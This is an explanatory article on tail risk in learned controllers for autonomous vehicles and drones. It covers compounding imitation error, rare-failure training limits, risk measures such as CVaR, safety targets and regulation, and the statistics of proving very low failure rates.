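# Robustness and resilience to tail risks in learned control systems

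## Learned controllers and their rare failures

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into actions. Many times a second, it reads a speed, distance or angle and uses it to set a brake, rotor or joint. Engineers traditionally wrote controllers by hand, as formulas or rules. In a learned controller, a trained model, usually a neural network, does some or all of the work of choosing actions. Engineers also call this a "learning-enabled component". Driverless taxis, drones and walking robots use learned controllers.

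Most learned controllers are trained by imitation learning or reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, the model copies recordings of an expert, such as a human driver. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm runs the model, usually in a simulator, and adjusts it towards actions that earned a higher score, called the reward. Both methods can produce controllers that work very well in ordinary conditions. Tail risk is the part of the expected harm that comes from rare, severe outcomes, and it can determine whether a car or an aircraft may be used at all. The failures that cause these outcomes are too rare to appear in ordinary testing, and mostly too rare to appear in training.

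### How feedback enlarges a small error

A controller runs in closed loop when each action depends on the machine's current state, and in open loop when it issues actions without measuring that state. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) sets out this distinction for learned controllers. Closed-loop control is normally safer. If a car drifts left, for example, the sensors register the drift and the controller steers back. But the controller's actions also determine which inputs it gets next, which creates a difficulty for any controller trained on examples.

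*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains how an imitator's mistakes can compound. Suppose the imitator picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the expert met. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, a run of T steps would contain about Tε of them. But a wrong action can carry the machine into a situation that the recordings never covered, where its error rate is no longer ε. One early mistake can lead to mistakes on up to T later steps, so the expected number can reach T²ε. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and a run of 100 steps, that is an average of up to one mistake per run, instead of one per hundred runs.

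In some problems, an imitator's total error grows with the square of the task's length, but in many it does not. Growth is roughly linear when the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps and the training data include the states that the imitator's mistakes lead to. DAgger collects this data by running the imitator and having the expert supply the right action for every state it reached. These examples are added to the data, the imitator is retrained, and the process repeats. DAgger was tested on steering in a racing game, among other tasks.

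The T²ε bound assumes that an imitator usually matches the expert's action exactly. That is reasonable when the action is a choice among a few buttons, but a model's output for a continuous action, such as a steering angle, is practically always a little off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error in operation can then exceed the error on the expert's recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps, even in a stable system, where the effect of a small push dies away by itself. The proof uses two possible machines, each with its own expert, and gives the imitator too little data to tell which one it has. Copying the expert closely then destabilises one of the two. On a simulated system of this kind, sending no commands eventually performed better than every learned controller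 tested.

That is a worst case, and Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid it. A controller can output a short sequence of actions and execute it without measuring again (action chunking), or draw its actions from a diffusion model, the kind of generative model behind many image generators. Demonstrations that spread widely enough around the expert's usual path also help. Robot builders already use action chunking and diffusion models, which may partly explain why their imitators do better than the theorem's worst case. Still, a low error rate on recorded data is poor evidence that a controller will perform well over a long run in closed loop.

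### What counts as a failure

Most errors do no harm. Braking a tenth of a second late, for example, usually makes no difference. To count failures, one first needs a written requirement that each run either meets or violates. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a failure as any trajectory, or sequence of states over time, that violates the requirement. In one of its examples, two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time.

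The failure probability is then the chance that a run breaks the requirement, given a stated distribution of conditions:

P(fail) = E[ 1{ f(x) ∉ ψ } ]

x is a sequence of disturbances such as gusts, sensor noise or another driver's braking, f(x) is the resulting trajectory, and ψ is the requirement. The term in brackets is 1 if the trajectory breaks the requirement and 0 otherwise. E averages this term over all disturbance sequences, weighting each sequence by its probability.

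*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) gives a small example in which a simulated drone must stay below 1.5 metres throughout a five-second flight and above 0.92 metres after the first second. A hundred million simulated flights gave a failure probability of about 0.0137, or one flight in 73. The drone has a conventional hand-designed controller, but the same definition of failure probability applies to a learned one. The figure depends on the assumed spread of starting states as well as on the drone, so a wider spread would give a different result.

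An example with invented numbers shows the scale of the problem. A learned controller brakes a car that is following another. An encounter is any occasion on which a controller could fail, here the leading car braking hard, and a failure is a collision with that car. (Exposure can also be measured in miles or flight hours.) Each car meets one encounter per 1,000 miles, so a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week has 4,000 encounters a week, or 208,000 a year. A failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per encounter would mean about 21 collisions a year, and 1 in 100,000 would mean about 2.

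Even with the worse of these controllers, which collides once in 10 million miles, the whole fleet would have no collisions in about two out of every three weeks.

### Why training barely touches rare failures

Reinforcement learning usually trains a controller to raise its average reward, which a rare failure hardly changes. Suppose that a smooth stop in the braking example earns 1 point and a collision loses 100. Cutting the failure probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 prevents about 19 collisions a year across the fleet and raises the average score by 0.009 points. Making every stop one per cent smoother raises it slightly more, by 0.01. Imitation learning has the same weakness. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) says that statistical learning tends to reach a low overall error rate by sacrificing performance on rare cases to improve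 it on common ones.

An engineer can raise the penalty for a collision, or replace the average loss with a measure of the worst losses, such as value at risk (the loss exceeded only with a chosen small probability) or conditional value at risk (the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes). Either change corrects how the objective weighs rare failures, but neither provides more examples of them.

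Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, call this shortage the curse of rarity. The events that carry the needed information are so rare that most of the data contain almost none of it. A training algorithm estimates the gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters, by averaging over a batch of samples. If normal events contribute nothing to the gradient on average, they only add noise to this estimate. A filtered estimate, which sets every normal sample's contribution to zero, is then just as correct on average and varies far less. If the size of a sample's contribution also does not depend on whether the event is critical, the ordinary estimate has at least 1/p times the variance of the filtered one, where p is the share of critical events.

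Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential in rarity, which sounds more dramatic than it is because they define rarity as the negative base-10 logarithm of p. When events become ten times rarer, the variance of the estimate grows about tenfold. An earlier version of the argument, Liu and Feng's *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), gives one in a million as an example of p. At that rate, about 99 of every 100 batches of 10,000 samples would contain no critical event, and noise alone would drive their parameter updates.

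The two assumptions are idealisations. Liu and Feng argue that the one about the size of contributions holds roughly at the start of training, when the parameters are still close to random, and that neither has to hold strictly in practice. The direction of the effect seems hard to dispute, and the problem gets worse as the system improves. A fleet that goes from 21 collisions a year to 2 also loses nine tenths of its most informative data. Collecting only collisions would not be enough either. The 2022 version points out that training also needs near misses, where the car avoided the crash, because the gradient depends on what worked as well as on what failed.

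### How learned controllers differ from hand-written ones

Hand-written controllers also have rare failures. But an engineer who writes a braking rule starts from a specification of what the rule must do for each range of speeds and gaps, and someone else can check the rule against it. The National Academies observe that the specification for a learned component is its set of training examples. This set is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every camera image combined with every laser scan.

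Between training examples, a learned controller's safety depends on the assumption that an input between two familiar ones will produce a response between the two familiar responses. Neural networks do not reliably behave this way. Far from the examples, even this assumption does not apply, and the fitted function may output a sensible command or full throttle. A model can also fit the examples for the wrong reason. The National Academies cite a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background to identify bears. Tests that only showed bears in snow would not reveal this flaw.

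Every copy of a learned controller also has the same flaws, as is true of all software. A second computer running the same program therefore gives little protection against a design error, whereas a second pump does protect against the first one wearing out. An engineer can often trace a failure in hand-written code to a faulty line and work out where else it will matter, but a flaw in a neural network is spread over a great many parameters. Human drivers have different flaws from one another, but if the braking controller misjudges distance in low winter sun, every car in the fleet misjudges it on the same morning, so failures are correlated as well as rare.

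### Robustness, resilience and reliability

Robustness and resilience are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. Suppose a gust hits a drone that must stay within one metre of its planned path.

A control system is robust if it continues to meet its specification in unusual conditions, or in conditions that differ from those in training. The drone is robust in this sense if the gust pushes it only 40 centimetres sideways, which is within its requirement. Resilience means limiting the harm and regaining safe operation after a violation, or when one is about to happen. If the gust blows the drone three metres off and it gets back quickly, it has broken the requirement but shown resilience. *Fundamental Concepts of Cyber Resilience* (2018), which deals with computer systems under attack, makes a similar distinction, in which robustness determines how much damage a disturbance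 does and resilience determines how quickly the system recovers.

*An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives a measurable definition of resilience in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. A system must recover from a violation within a time α and then comply for at least a time β. If α is 5 seconds and β is 20, a drone that returns to its path after 2 seconds and stays there for 30 passes with 3 seconds to spare on recovery and 10 on durability. An ordinary safety requirement, such as "always stay within one metre", would record the same flight simply as a failure. Chen and colleagues think that is too blunt for tasks like lane keeping, where a car crowded by its neighbour may have to cross the line briefly. The stricter requirement does suit collisions, because a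 braking controller can restore a following distance that has shrunk too far, but after hitting the car ahead it can only limit the damage.

A drone that crashes in every such gust is neither robust nor resilient to gusts, but it may still be reliable if it flies in a valley where one comes every ten years. NIST, the US standards institute, adopts an international definition of reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failing, over a given time and under given conditions. Because reliability depends on those conditions, the same drone would be much less reliable on a windy coast.

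### Three ways a claimed failure rate can be wrong

Suppose the maker of the braking controller claims a failure probability of 1 in 100,000. The simplest objection is that the maker has tested too little. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once every 110,000 episodes. Someone who tested it for 10,000 episodes would most likely have seen no falls and called it safe. Uesato and colleagues point out that it takes at least 1/ε episodes of random testing to be reasonably confident that a failure rate is below ε. For the braking controller, that is at least 100,000 encounters, or 25 weeks of driving by the entire fleet.

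A simulator can run 100,000 encounters far sooner, but the claim then depends on the simulator's accuracy. If its tyres grip better or its leading cars brake more gently than real ones, the estimate may be wrong for real roads. More runs would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate. Data from real roads can also mislead. The National Academies warn that error rates rise when the mix of situations changes and formerly rare cases become common, as when a fleet tested in a dry city moves to a wet one.

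The remaining possibility is a failure that nobody thought to model. The car ahead may have dead brake lights, or tow a low trailer that the sensors miss. If the simulator includes neither, the estimate omits the resulting collisions, however often they happen on the road. The National Academies describe many of the places where such machines work as open worlds, in which new kinds of object appear even within the approved operating conditions (places, weather, speeds and tasks). If such surprises are heavy-tailed, those still unseen carry much of the total risk, even when the list of known hazards is long. Engineers can hold back some known oddities and test whether the system notices them. That works only if future oddities resemble the known ones, which nobody can check before the machine is in use.

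## Deciding what counts as failure and how rare it must be

Setting a target such as "1 collision in 100,000 encounters" requires deciding which event to count, what exposure to count it against, how to grade the harm, and how low the rate must be.

### The event

Failures of a yes-or-no requirement, such as "never touch the car ahead", are easy to count, but a car that stops ten centimetres short scores the same as one that stops ten metres short. A continuous margin captures this difference. For cars, a common choice is time to collision, the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 12 metres behind and closing at 8 metres per second has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. The lowest value during an encounter shows how close the car came to crashing.

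Time to collision can miss dangerous situations, though. Two cars travelling at 70 mph a metre apart have an infinite time to collision as long as their speeds match. Someone also has to choose a threshold below which an encounter counts as a failure. The braking example therefore keeps collision, a yes-or-no event, as its target.

Even a collision needs a careful definition. A controller could avoid hitting the car ahead by braking at every shadow, but then cars behind would start hitting it. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) imagine a robotaxi fleet with twice as many rear-end crashes as human drivers have. The driver behind is always blamed, so a record of the fleet's at-fault crashes would leave these out. Koopman and Widen want a fleet to do better than human drivers on both at-fault crashes and total crashes. In *How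 Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman largely drops blame and asks whether the vehicle could reasonably have avoided the crash. This test is more useful for improving a controller, but someone has to judge each case.

Some failures involve no collision. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites at least 55 reports from San Francisco's emergency services of robotaxis interfering with their work, a count that later rose to 74. A robotaxi may block a fire engine because it stopped as a precaution against a crash, and a target that counts only collisions would not include this as a failure.

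### The unit of exposure

With one encounter per 1,000 miles, 1 collision in 100,000 encounters is the same as 1 in 100 million miles, or 1 in about 3.3 million hours at an average of 30 mph. The choice of unit matters when comparing controllers. If a second controller brakes exactly as well as the first but takes quieter roads and has half as many encounters per mile, its collision rate per mile is half as high, even though its rate per encounter is the same.

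A rate per mile captures that advantage, but it also makes a fleet look safer if it drives on easy roads. Koopman and Widen report that in Pennsylvania the most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest. Koopman would rather count deaths per head of population, because cheap robotaxis could add traffic and draw passengers away from public transport, which is safer than cars. Total deaths could then rise even if the fleet were safer per mile than human drivers. But deaths per head also include the risk of trips that people are glad to make, which counts against the fleet, so the measure suits a city planning its transport better than an engineer comparing two controllers.

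### Severity, and the trouble with averages

ISO 26262, an international standard on malfunctions in road vehicles, defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. It sorts severity into four classes, from no injury to fatal injury.

Aviation regulators limit how often each class of failure may occur. Under European and US certification guidance for large aircraft, a "major" failure, which significantly reduces safety margins, may occur on average no more than once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit for a "hazardous" failure, which could kill or seriously injure a few people, is once in 10 million hours. The limit for a "catastrophic" failure, which could kill many people and usually destroys the aircraft, is once in a billion hours.

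The alternative is to put every outcome on one scale of loss. Suppose a dented bumper counts as 1, a wrecked car as 10 and a disabling injury as 100. Controller A wrecks a car in 2% of encounters. Controller B dents a bumper in 10% of encounters and causes a disabling injury in 0.1%. Neither causes any other losses. These rates are far too high for a real road, but they keep the arithmetic short. Both controllers have an average loss of 0.2 per encounter, so the average doesn't distinguish them, even though only B disables anyone.

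### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Two measures from finance look at the bad end of the distribution instead. Let L be the loss in one encounter and α a level such as 0.99. Value at risk (VaR) is then

VaR_α(L) = the smallest t for which P(L ≤ t) ≥ α

At the 99% level, value at risk (VaR) is the smallest loss that no more than 1% of encounters exceed. Controller A loses nothing in 98% of encounters, short of 99%, so its VaR is 10. Controller B loses at most 1 in 99.9% of encounters, so its VaR is 1, and B looks far safer. B would look just as safe if its rare loss were a million instead of 100, because VaR doesn't depend on the size of losses beyond the threshold.

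Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the losses in the worst 1 − α of encounters:

CVaR_α(L) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR_u(L) du, with u running from α to 1

The worst 5% of B's encounters are the 0.1% that lose 100 and another 4.9% that lose 1, so their average loss is (0.1 × 100 + 4.9 × 1) / 5, or 2.98. The worst 5% of A's encounters are the 2% that lose 10 and another 3% that lose nothing, so their average loss is 4.

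| Measure | Controller A | Controller B | Safer by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.2 | 0.2 | neither |
| VaR at 99% | 10 | 1 | B |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 4 | 2.98 | B |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 10 | 10.9 | A |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 10 | 100 | A |

The controllers' ranking flips at about the worst 1.1% of encounters, so an engineer who has settled on CVaR still has to choose the level. That choice is a judgement about how much everyday damage is worth accepting to avoid a rare disaster. The team should make it before seeing the test results, because otherwise they could pick the level that favours their own controller.

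To compute CVaR from its definition, one has to find VaR first. In 2000, Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula that finds both at once:

CVaR_α(L) = min over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / (1 − α) }

For controller B and the worst 1%, t = 0 gives 20, t = 1 gives 1 + (0.001 × 99) / 0.01 = 10.9, and t = 100 gives 100. The minimum, 10.9, is the CVaR, and the t that produces it, 1, is the VaR. The formula contains only an ordinary average, which a computer can estimate from samples, so CVaR is practical for training.

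CVaR is also a coherent risk measure, which means it meets four conditions. If one system's losses are always at least as large as another's, its risk must be at least as high. Doubling every loss must double the risk. Adding 5 to every loss must raise the risk by 5. The risk of two losses combined must not exceed the sum of their separate risks, a condition called subadditivity.

VaR can break this last condition. Suppose low sun and unlit trailers are independent hazards, each with a 0.8% chance per day of causing a loss of 100. Each hazard alone causes no loss on 99.2% of days, so its VaR at 99% is zero. But at least one of them causes a loss on about 1.6% of days, so their joint VaR is 100. A reviewer who checked the hazards one at a time would pass both. CVaR over the worst 1% of days is 80 for each hazard and about 101 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 160.

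### When a sample average misleads

CVaR is hard to estimate because it averages the part of the distribution with the fewest data. Even the plain average can mislead. In a test of 1,000 encounters, controller B has a 37% chance of never producing its loss of 100, in which case its average loss comes out at about 0.1 instead of 0.2. Collecting four times as much data halves the typical error.

If losses are heavy-tailed, more testing helps much less. In a Pareto distribution, for example, the chance of a loss greater than x is 1/xᵃ for any x above 1. If a is 1.1, the true average loss is 11. More than half of that average comes from losses that occur less than once in 1,000 encounters, and 28% comes from losses rarer than one in a million. Halving the typical error of the sample average takes about 2,000 times as much data. If a is 1 or less, the true average and CVaR are both infinite, and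 the sample average tends to grow as testing continues. VaR remains finite, and engineers can still estimate it, because it doesn't depend on how large the losses beyond it are.

Physical limits cap the harm that one car can do in one encounter. Losses for a whole fleet may have a heavier tail because a defective software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before anyone withdrew it, as Koopman and Widen warn. One sign of a heavy tail is a running average that jumps whenever a new worst case arrives.

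### Where numerical targets come from

The aviation figure of one in a billion comes from old accident records and a rough division. Serious accidents with operational or airframe-related causes happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them, which allows each condition to occur once per billion flight hours.

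Engineers calculate such a figure from the failure rates of parts and from redundancy, rather than demonstrating it by flying for a billion hours. If two independent components each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation doesn't work for software, because identical copies share their errors. The certification guidance therefore requires stricter development as the severity of a failure rises, instead of assigning a probability to software errors. That development process depends on tracing code back to written requirements, which is hard to do for a trained model. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, has been working on an equivalent for machine learning. The second issue of its concept paper, from 2024, sets objectives for managing data, training and verification in systems that assist or work alongside people,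 and leaves more autonomous systems for later.

Self-driving cars are usually compared with human drivers. Koopman and Widen put the human rate at about one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom, from data available in 2022 and 2023. A fleet with one death per 100 million miles would do better than the US average but much worse than the UK average.

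Even within one country, a fair comparison is difficult. The human average includes drunk drivers, snow and old cars, while a robotaxi may be new and drive only in good weather. A new car's automatic emergency braking can also make up for a poor computer driver, which Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis by Goodall in which early adopters of a driver-supervised automation feature crashed an estimated 11% more often with it on than off, yet their cars still did much better than the average US vehicle.

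People also disagree about how much safer than a human driver the computer should be. Koopman and Widen cite a RAND report by Kalra and Groves (2017), which popularised the idea that 10% safer is enough. They also cite a study by Liu and colleagues in which four to five times as safe was tolerable, but broad acceptance required a hundredfold improvement. For the United States, these targets range from one death in about 82 million miles to one in 7.4 billion.

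The main road-vehicle standards start from a definition of acceptable risk, not from a crash rate. ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where "unreasonable" means unacceptable by society's moral standards. It covers only harm from malfunctions. A learned controller that fails to detect a low trailer may be working as designed, so ISO 21448 (2022) adds hazards that arise from incomplete specifications or technical limits, such as a sensor's range. Developers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour and try to shrink the set of unknown ones until the remaining risk is reasonable.

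UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles whose third edition appeared in 2023, calls for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Koopman and Widen note that ISO 26262 doesn't explicitly require adding up the risks of unrelated hazards, whereas UL 4600 strongly recommends it. Adding them up would reveal the combined risk of low sun and unlit trailers in the example above. But UL 4600 leaves it to whoever writes the safety case to define the acceptable level of risk.

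The United Nations' vehicle-standards forum adopted the newest rules, the first global regulations for fully automated driving, on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that a system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. The January draft, as quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, used the phrase "a competent and careful human driver". That standard is higher than average human driving, which includes drunk and distracted driving. It is also harder to turn into a rate, because national crash statistics don't separate careful drivers from the rest.

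In May 2026, the UK proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply this benchmark (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). They could compare the system with a reference driver or assess particular behaviours. The draft regulations rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests (session reports in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The European Union's type-approval rules similarly require manufacturers to document that a system is free of unreasonable risk (EUR-Lex).

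The UN rules may not apply anywhere yet. They were expected to enter into force about a month after adoption, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), but a UN official gave the date as January 2027 in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report published by The Korea Herald. The forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals, but the United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. China is also writing mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

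### The dispute over "safe enough"

Koopman and Widen think a manufacturer must prove that its cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do in comparable conditions, but that this is not enough, because a total doesn't show who is hurt or how. They quote Goodall's example of a vehicle that saves 1,000 car occupants but kills 100 more pedestrians, which people might reject even though 900 fewer die. In Koopman's more extreme example, US road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, killed by a speeding robotaxi that has just run a red light. He expects, probably rightly, that public anger about the children would outweigh any talk of the lives saved.

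Koopman and Widen also argue from the law. Courts judge negligence case by case, so a perfect 40-year record does not excuse a driver who runs a red light drunk. Koopman and Widen conclude that a fleet must meet several constraints at once. It must match comparable human drivers overall, avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable groups and almost never drive negligently. It must also follow industry standards, keep the risk of each behaviour reasonable and address ethical concerns, such as who takes the blame for a crash.

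The counterargument is that delay also causes deaths. If all US driving switched to vehicles that were 10% safer, about 4,000 fewer people would die each year, and waiting for something near perfect would give up that benefit every year. In Koopman's imagined world, banning the robotaxis would lead to 30,000 more deaths a year. His example is good evidence of what the public would refuse to accept, but less so of what a regulator should do.

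The two positions are closer than they seem. Koopman says that once a system crashes less often than human drivers, it is not worth delaying deployment to lower its crash rate further. The remaining disagreement is about whether some other failing, such as driving past stopped school buses, should keep an otherwise safer fleet off the road.

The number of deaths caused by delaying safer cars depends on the size of the fleet and the length of the delay. The fleet in the braking example drives 208 million miles a year, a distance over which average US drivers would have about 2.8 fatalities. If the fleet were 10% safer, it would prevent about 0.28 deaths a year, so holding it back for a month to fix a known fault would lead to about 0.02 more deaths on average. Keeping such cars off all US roads for ten years would lead to about 40,000 more. Preventable deaths are therefore a strong reason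 not to wait indefinitely for near-perfect cars, but a weak reason not to wait briefly for a repair.

It also depends on knowing that the cars are safer. Koopman writes that no company has enough data yet to draw a credible conclusion about death rates, so anyone who deploys a fleet based on a 10% improvement is relying on a prediction.

### A target for the braking controller

The braking controller's target is 1 collision in 100,000 encounters, or about two a year across the fleet. Any contact with the car ahead counts as a collision, regardless of speed or fault. This is strict compared with human driving, since it allows one contact per 100 million miles, while US traffic produces a death about every 74 million miles. It is still much looser than the aviation standard, at about 300 times the hourly rate allowed for a single catastrophic failure condition, although few contacts between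 cars are catastrophic.

The maker adds two conditions, in line with Koopman and Widen's argument. Other drivers must not hit the car from behind more often than they hit comparable human-driven cars, and no group of road users may face a higher risk than it does from human drivers. Checking the second condition takes even more data than checking the main target. If 1 in 50 vehicles ahead is a motorcycle, the fleet has about 4,160 encounters with motorcycles a year. A controller that hit motorcycles ten times as often as the target allows would still hit only one every 2.4 years.

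## What failure-free operation can prove

To show that the braking controller meets its target, the maker can put the fleet on the road and count collisions. The best possible result is no collisions, and how much that proves depends on the number of encounters, provided that the controller and its conditions stay the same and the encounters are independent.

### The rule of three

If the failure probability per encounter is p, the chance of getting through n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

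(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a target of 1 in 100,000, n has to be about 300,000 encounters, or 300 million miles, which takes the fleet about 75 weeks. The 100,000 encounters mentioned earlier were only a bare minimum, because a controller that fails on average once in 100,000 encounters has a 37% chance of getting through that many without a collision.

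The 95% means that a controller worse than the target would fail the test at least 95% of the time, not that a controller that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the target. Even a controller that just meets the target, failing on average once in 100,000 encounters, has only a 5% chance of a clean run. One that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance. A maker who wants a good chance of passing therefore needs a controller that is far better than the target.

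### After a few collisions

If there are k failures in n encounters, the upper limit is the p at which k or fewer failures would have had a 5% chance:

Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

This is the exact binomial limit. When failures are rare, the Poisson distribution gives almost the same answer and needs only the expected number of failures, m = np:

Σ (i = 0 to k) e⁻ᵐ mⁱ / i! = 0.05

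Dividing m by the target gives the number of encounters needed.

| Collisions seen | Upper limit on expected number (m) | Encounters needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 300,000 | 1.4 years |
| 1 | 4.74 | 474,000 | 2.3 years |
| 2 | 6.30 | 630,000 | 3.0 years |
| 3 | 7.75 | 775,000 | 3.7 years |
| 10 | 16.96 | 1,696,000 | 8.2 years |

The maker has to choose a row before the test starts. Suppose the plan is to stop at 300,000 encounters if there have been no collisions, but to continue to 474,000 if there has been one. A controller exactly at the limit then has two ways to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it again.

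### Hundreds of millions of miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research institute RAND, applies this arithmetic to road deaths. In 2013, the US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. An autonomous fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

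The 275 million miles applies to the easiest case, in which there are no deaths. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, since (1.96 / 0.2)² is 96, and at the human rate those would take 8.8 billion miles. A fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of proving that it is safer, and one that is only 5% safer would have to drive 215 billion. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the equivalent distance without injuries is only 3.9 million miles.

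Ten years later, some of these distances are more practical to drive. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week covers 275 million in 69 weeks, though 11 billion would still take more than 50 years. The fatality rate for human drivers also changes while the fleet accumulates miles. Kalra and Paddock note that it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. It was 1.12 in 2015, according to RAND testimony, and Koopman and Widen's more recent figure works out to about 1.35.

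Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot establish safety before release by test driving alone and need other methods. The main one is simulation. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* as flexible and scalable, but say it produces few rare failures unless the sampling favours them.

### One in a billion

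Showing that a system meets the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take much longer. By the rule of three, it would require 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 430 years for the braking fleet.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The first failure would take about 114,000 years on average with ten copies on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They then examined and rejected two ways of avoiding such a test.

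One way to estimate a very low failure rate is to extrapolate from debugging. The failure rate falls as testers remove bugs, and they can fit a curve to predict how low it will go. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after one bug had been removed to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 bugs had been removed, but the last bug would cause failures so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it.

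The other is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Testing also could not establish independence at the level required. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will most likely show no joint failure, even if that rate is a thousand times what independence predicts.

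Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the rate, the chance of a further time t without failure, after a time t₀ without one, is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

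Setting t equal to t₀ gives a probability of one half. After one year without a collision, the braking fleet therefore has even odds of another collision-free year. It would need 19 collision-free years to have a 95% chance of another. Similarly, a system must already have run for a billion hours without failure to have even odds of another billion failure-free hours.

Strong prior beliefs shorten the test, but the conclusion then depends mostly on those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand. The engineer needs nearly that much confidence in the system before the test begins. A good development record gives limited support for such a belief. If a company's last ten products all met their targets, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one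 will is 11 in 12.

I think these arguments are settled for a target of one failure in a billion hours, but the braking target is about 300 times less demanding per hour. A large fleet can gather useful evidence about whether a system meets the braking target within a few years, and the value of prior evidence then matters in practice.

### What prior evidence buys

Ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few engineers could defend such a prior, and with little or no failure data, its arbitrary details can determine the result. Conservative Bayesian inference, as developed by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, requires much less prior information. The assessor states how confident they are that the system has reached some engineering goal. Of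 all the priors that fit this statement, the method uses the one that leads to the lowest final confidence.

Take an assessor who is 90% sure, before road testing, that the braking controller fails at most once in a million encounters. When the road test is clean, the least favourable prior has only two points. It puts the whole 90% at exactly 1 in a million, the worst rate that the assessor's statement allows. The other 10% goes just above 1 in 100,000, because of all the unacceptable rates, that one is the hardest to expose by testing. With θ for the prior confidence, ε for the goal and p for the target, Bayes' theorem then gives

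final confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ ]

Reaching 95% takes about 83,000 failure-free encounters, or 21 weeks of driving, instead of 75. If the assessor starts out only 50% sure, it takes 327,000, and if 10% sure, 571,000. Weak prior evidence thus makes the conservative test longer than the classical one. (The comparison is a loose one, because this 95% is a probability that the controller meets the target, which the classical figure is not.)

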